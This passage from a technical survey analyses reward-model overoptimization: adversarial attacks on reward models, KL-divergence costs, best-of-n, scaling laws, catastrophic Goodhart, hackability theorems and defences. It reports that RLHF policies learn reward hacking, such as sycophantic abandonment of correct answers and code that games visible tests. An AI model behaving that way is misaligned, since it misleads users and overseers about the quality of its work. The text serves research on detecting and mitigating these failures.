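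REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang's method, searches for good responses that score low and bad responses that score high. To find the first kind, it starts from a policy that writes good responses. At each position, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and usually chooses the one that lowers the score most. To find the second kind, it uses a policy trained to write bad responses and favors tokens that raise the score. This enlarged one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs.

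Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models with four fixed kinds of alteration: added verbiage, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspellings. On average, they did less damage than before retraining, though capitalization did slightly more. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on one dataset and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on the other. Because the alterations were fixed, the test does not show whether a new search guided by the retrained model would find new errors. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the models are robust in general.

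Errors clearly moved in one of their side experiments. They trained the existing model further on the new pairs alone, instead of training a new model on the old and new pairs together. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 68.8 to 51.5 per cent, barely better than chance.

Tamber and colleagues most directly tested whether training against one attack protects a model from others, by running each attack against models trained on other attacks. Training on HotFlip swaps cut HotFlip's success rate from 95.3 to 68.3 per cent and that of simple edits from 93.3 to 73.7 per cent. Blank-filling replacements still succeeded 97.0 per cent of the time, although they needed an average of 76 steps instead of 49. Most of the errors that blank-filling exploits were still within its reach, and it also leaves the most readable text of the attacks.

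## Optimizing a policy against a reward model, with no neighbourhood

Searching for an adversarial example usually means starting from a text and looking for an error nearby. Best-of-n and RLHF start from a distribution of responses and shift probability towards those with high scores. A high-scoring response doesn't have to resemble any other response. If anything limits the shift, it is usually the KL penalty, which compares how probable each response was before and after training and doesn't depend on how many tokens two responses share. For a policy, how probable errors are under the starting policy and how highly the reward model scores them may therefore matter more than the distance to the nearest error.

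### The cost of reaching an error

Suppose the starting policy produces some kind of response, such as an overrated one, with probability p. Of all the policies that produce only those responses, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy keeps them in their existing proportions. Each of them becomes 1/p times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, which is ln(1/p) nats.

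An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 therefore costs 9.2 nats. A policy that produces the event only some of the time pays less. Raising its probability from p to a costs at least

a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

For the same event, this is 3.9 nats if a is one half and 0.6 nats if a is one tenth.

This calculation is the counterpart of expansion. A policy allowed K nats of KL divergence from its starting distribution can move entirely onto any set of responses whose starting probability is at least exp(−K), whatever the set's shape and however far its members are from other texts. Dohmatob's argument about spheres and cubes also starts with a divergence of ln(1/e) for an error region of probability e, but it then needs the distribution to have a property that converts nats into distance. Concentration of measure is irrelevant to the policy because its limit is already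 in nats.

In the earlier example of refusals and instructions, the base error rate was 1 per cent, and an attacker who could change only a few tokens could not raise the adversarial risk above 10 per cent. But a policy can produce the overrated responses every time with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference policy.

Best-of-n reaches rare events by sampling. The chance that n draws include an event of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It reaches 99 per cent at 459 draws for an event of probability 1 in 100, and at about 46,000 draws for 1 in 10,000. To find the KL divergence of best-of-n, rank all responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a random response is uniform. The highest rank among n draws has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of this density is

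ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 46,000 draws, that is 9.7 nats, only slightly more than the 9.2 nats calculated above.

### Only the highest scores matter

Best-of-n may draw an error without choosing it. Suppose again that errors have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that one response in 1,000 scores higher than any error. Among 46,000 draws, about 46 will outscore every error, so best-of-n will practically never choose an error. Even when n is about 950, the value at which choosing an error is most likely, it does so only 3.5 per cent of the time. If the errors instead outscore every other response, best-of-n chooses one 99 per cent of the time at 46,000 draws. Underrated responses don't cause this problem, because selection avoids them, but the policy may lose some good answers.

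The base error rate therefore matters less than the quality of the responses at the top of the ranking. Let t(u) be the average true quality of responses with rank u. The average true quality of the response that best-of-n chooses is then

T(n) = ∫ t(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, T(n) comes to depend only on the values of t near u = 1. If true quality falls as the score rises among the very highest scores, T(n) eventually falls too. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect this in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that strong optimization pushes a policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, and that superficial features dominate the scores of such responses.

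Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem about the shape of this curve for best-of-n and similar methods with a single setting for the strength of selection. According to the theorem, average true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Only the rise followed by a fall is reward hacking by their definition.

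The theorem is meant to hold for any bounded true reward, but that is too strong. If t(u) = 1.08u − 1.92u² + u³, then T(n) is 0.150 for n = 1, 0.160 for n = 2, 0.151 for n = 10 and 0.158 for n = 100, so it turns twice. The proof relies on a result about sign changes that requires a fixed function of u, but applies it to a function that also depends on n. For best-of-n, integration by parts avoids the problem. It gives

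T′(n) = ∫ t′(u) · (−ln u) · uⁿ du

Here −ln u is positive and doesn't depend on n, so the result about sign changes does apply. T therefore has at most as many turning points as t. If true quality first rises with the score and then falls, there is at most one best value of n.

### Overoptimization since 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure such curves carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model, then optimized policies against the proxies and recorded the gold score.

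The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the results, where α and β depend on the proxy:

- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

By the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

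They also considered the simplest explanation, that a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with the same variance, true quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score. Selecting for higher scores then improves quality less than it appears to, but never lowers it. The observed decline therefore requires either a different kind of noise or errors that depend on the response's quality.

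Later work found the same pattern in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the achievable gain. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons and with a budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

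σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving K holds because raising the average of a normal variable by g standard deviations costs at least g²/2 nats. The limit involving M holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the largest of N normal values is typically no more than about √(2 · ln N) standard deviations above the average. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

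Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M), and for the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant. M and √M fitted much worse.

Their theorem explains a ceiling on true reward but not a decline in it. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, so a policy's average proxy score equals its average true reward, and further optimization cannot reduce either. True reward can decline only if the reward model lacks this property, for example because it gives unfamiliar responses scores that the data don't support.

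The limit involving K applies to losses as well as gains. If true quality is normally distributed under the starting policy, a policy with a budget of 9.2 nats can have an average true quality at most 4.3 standard deviations below the starting average. This limit holds for every reward model, but it allows too large a drop to be reassuring.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent noise with a heavy enough tail can make a KL penalty ineffective. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from that policy arbitrarily close to zero.

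1. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c.
2. Each of those scores is at least t, so the average score rises by about c or more.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(score > t)).
4. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Scores above 10,000 occur once in a trillion responses and average 15,000. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses raises its average score by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the original policy. If the scores had a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, the same rise would require 150 nats.

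If true quality has a light tail, a policy with a KL divergence close to zero from the starting policy has almost the same average quality, so almost all of the gain in score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The resulting policy is no better than the starting policy, but not much worse. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

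The theorem also can't apply literally to text, because a model with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat scores as effectively heavy-tailed if they follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to large enough values.

They checked this for two reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. Samples of this size reveal little about responses rarer than 1 in 16,000, which a policy can reach with a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model.

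Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its probability under the Llama model was only about exp(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could always give a response that scored in the top 1 in 600,000. A KL penalty is therefore a good defence against a single improbable string. It is also a good defence against the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found, unless there are so many such strings that together they are fairly probable.

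Another theorem applies when error and true quality are independent, both have light tails, and true quality has no upper limit. Average true quality under the best policy then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. With a penalty of β per nat, the best policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(score/β). Since the score is the sum of true quality and error, this factor is the product of a term for quality and a term for error. Quality and error therefore stay independent under the best policy, which favours high quality exactly as it would if there were no error.

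Independence between error and true quality is essential. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a standard normal distribution. If a response's true quality is within 1 standard deviation of the mean, its score includes normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. All other scores are exact. Responses that score 1.5 have an average true quality of 0.89, but those that score 4 average only 0.29, because nearly all of them are mediocre responses with a large error. As the score rises further, the average approaches 1 (the paper says 0) instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues think the decline that Gao and colleagues observed is most likely due to dependence between error and quality.

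### Unhackable rewards

Some theorems do cover almost every learned reward, but they prove less about harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. It proves that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose responses at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies in the same order.

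Even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can fail this test. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true values of 0, 1 and 3, and the reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives the first and third responses equally often has an average score and an average true value of 1.5. A policy that always gives the second response has a higher score, 2, but a lower true value, 1.

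A policy's average score and average true value are both linear in the probabilities of its responses. Some small shift of probability will therefore raise one average and lower the other, unless the scores for each prompt equal the true values multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant. The factor must be the same for all prompts, though the constant can vary. A reward model trained on a finite number of preferences is unlikely to meet this condition exactly.

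This result requires neither a base error rate nor concentration, but it doesn't imply that optimizing the proxy produces a bad policy. In the example, a policy that maximizes the score always gives the third response, which is the best. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, which is the same under both rewards, so it chooses the same response as it would with the true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, and they leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimization.

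For finite sets of policies, they state that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies not all lie on a line. For example, policies that mix the same two responses in different proportions lie on a line. Any reward that isn't constant on these policies rises or falls steadily along the line, so two such rewards rank the policies in either the same order or the opposite order.

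The paper also extends the impossibility result from rewards to world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions. An agent that plans with an imperfect world model may prefer a policy that is worse in reality, and restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't always prevent this. The extension matters little for a policy that only writes text, because the effect of adding a token to a text is known exactly.

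*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers fear. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. By this definition, a learned reward can be safe without being perfect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking in this sense.

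### Early stopping, penalties and ensembles

If true quality rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the best setting from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. They also use it to tune a softer form of best-of-n, which usually picks a high-scoring response but not always the highest. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of responses, the soft version achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onward. The method requires a trustworthy measure of true quality. If the proxy is misleading from the start, the best choice is not to optimize at all.

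A KL penalty may have much the same effect as stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Limiting the reward model's scores prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but if the limit preserves the ranking of responses, best-of-n still selects the same one.

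Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a score only if they agree. If four models each independently overrate 1 per cent of responses, all four overrate only one response in 100 million. Moving a policy entirely onto such responses would require a KL divergence of 18.4 nats from the original policy, instead of 4.6 for a single model. But models trained on similar data tend to share errors, and if they all overrate the same responses, the required divergence stays at 4.6 nats.

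Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several defences in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming | Solutions that pass hidden tests |
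|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| RLHF without a defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Exploit detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble both reduced hacking, but they also reduced the gains in helpfulness. Of the models trained with RLHF, the one trained with the paper's own exploit detector did best on every measure except helpfulness, where it nearly matched undefended RLHF. The detector uses the reward model's internal representations to flag likely exploits, which are responses that don't deserve their scores, and lowers their reward. Beigi and colleagues trained the detector against a policy that searched for exploits, then kept it fixed while they trained the final policy. With longer training, the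 final policy could therefore still find exploits that the detector misses.
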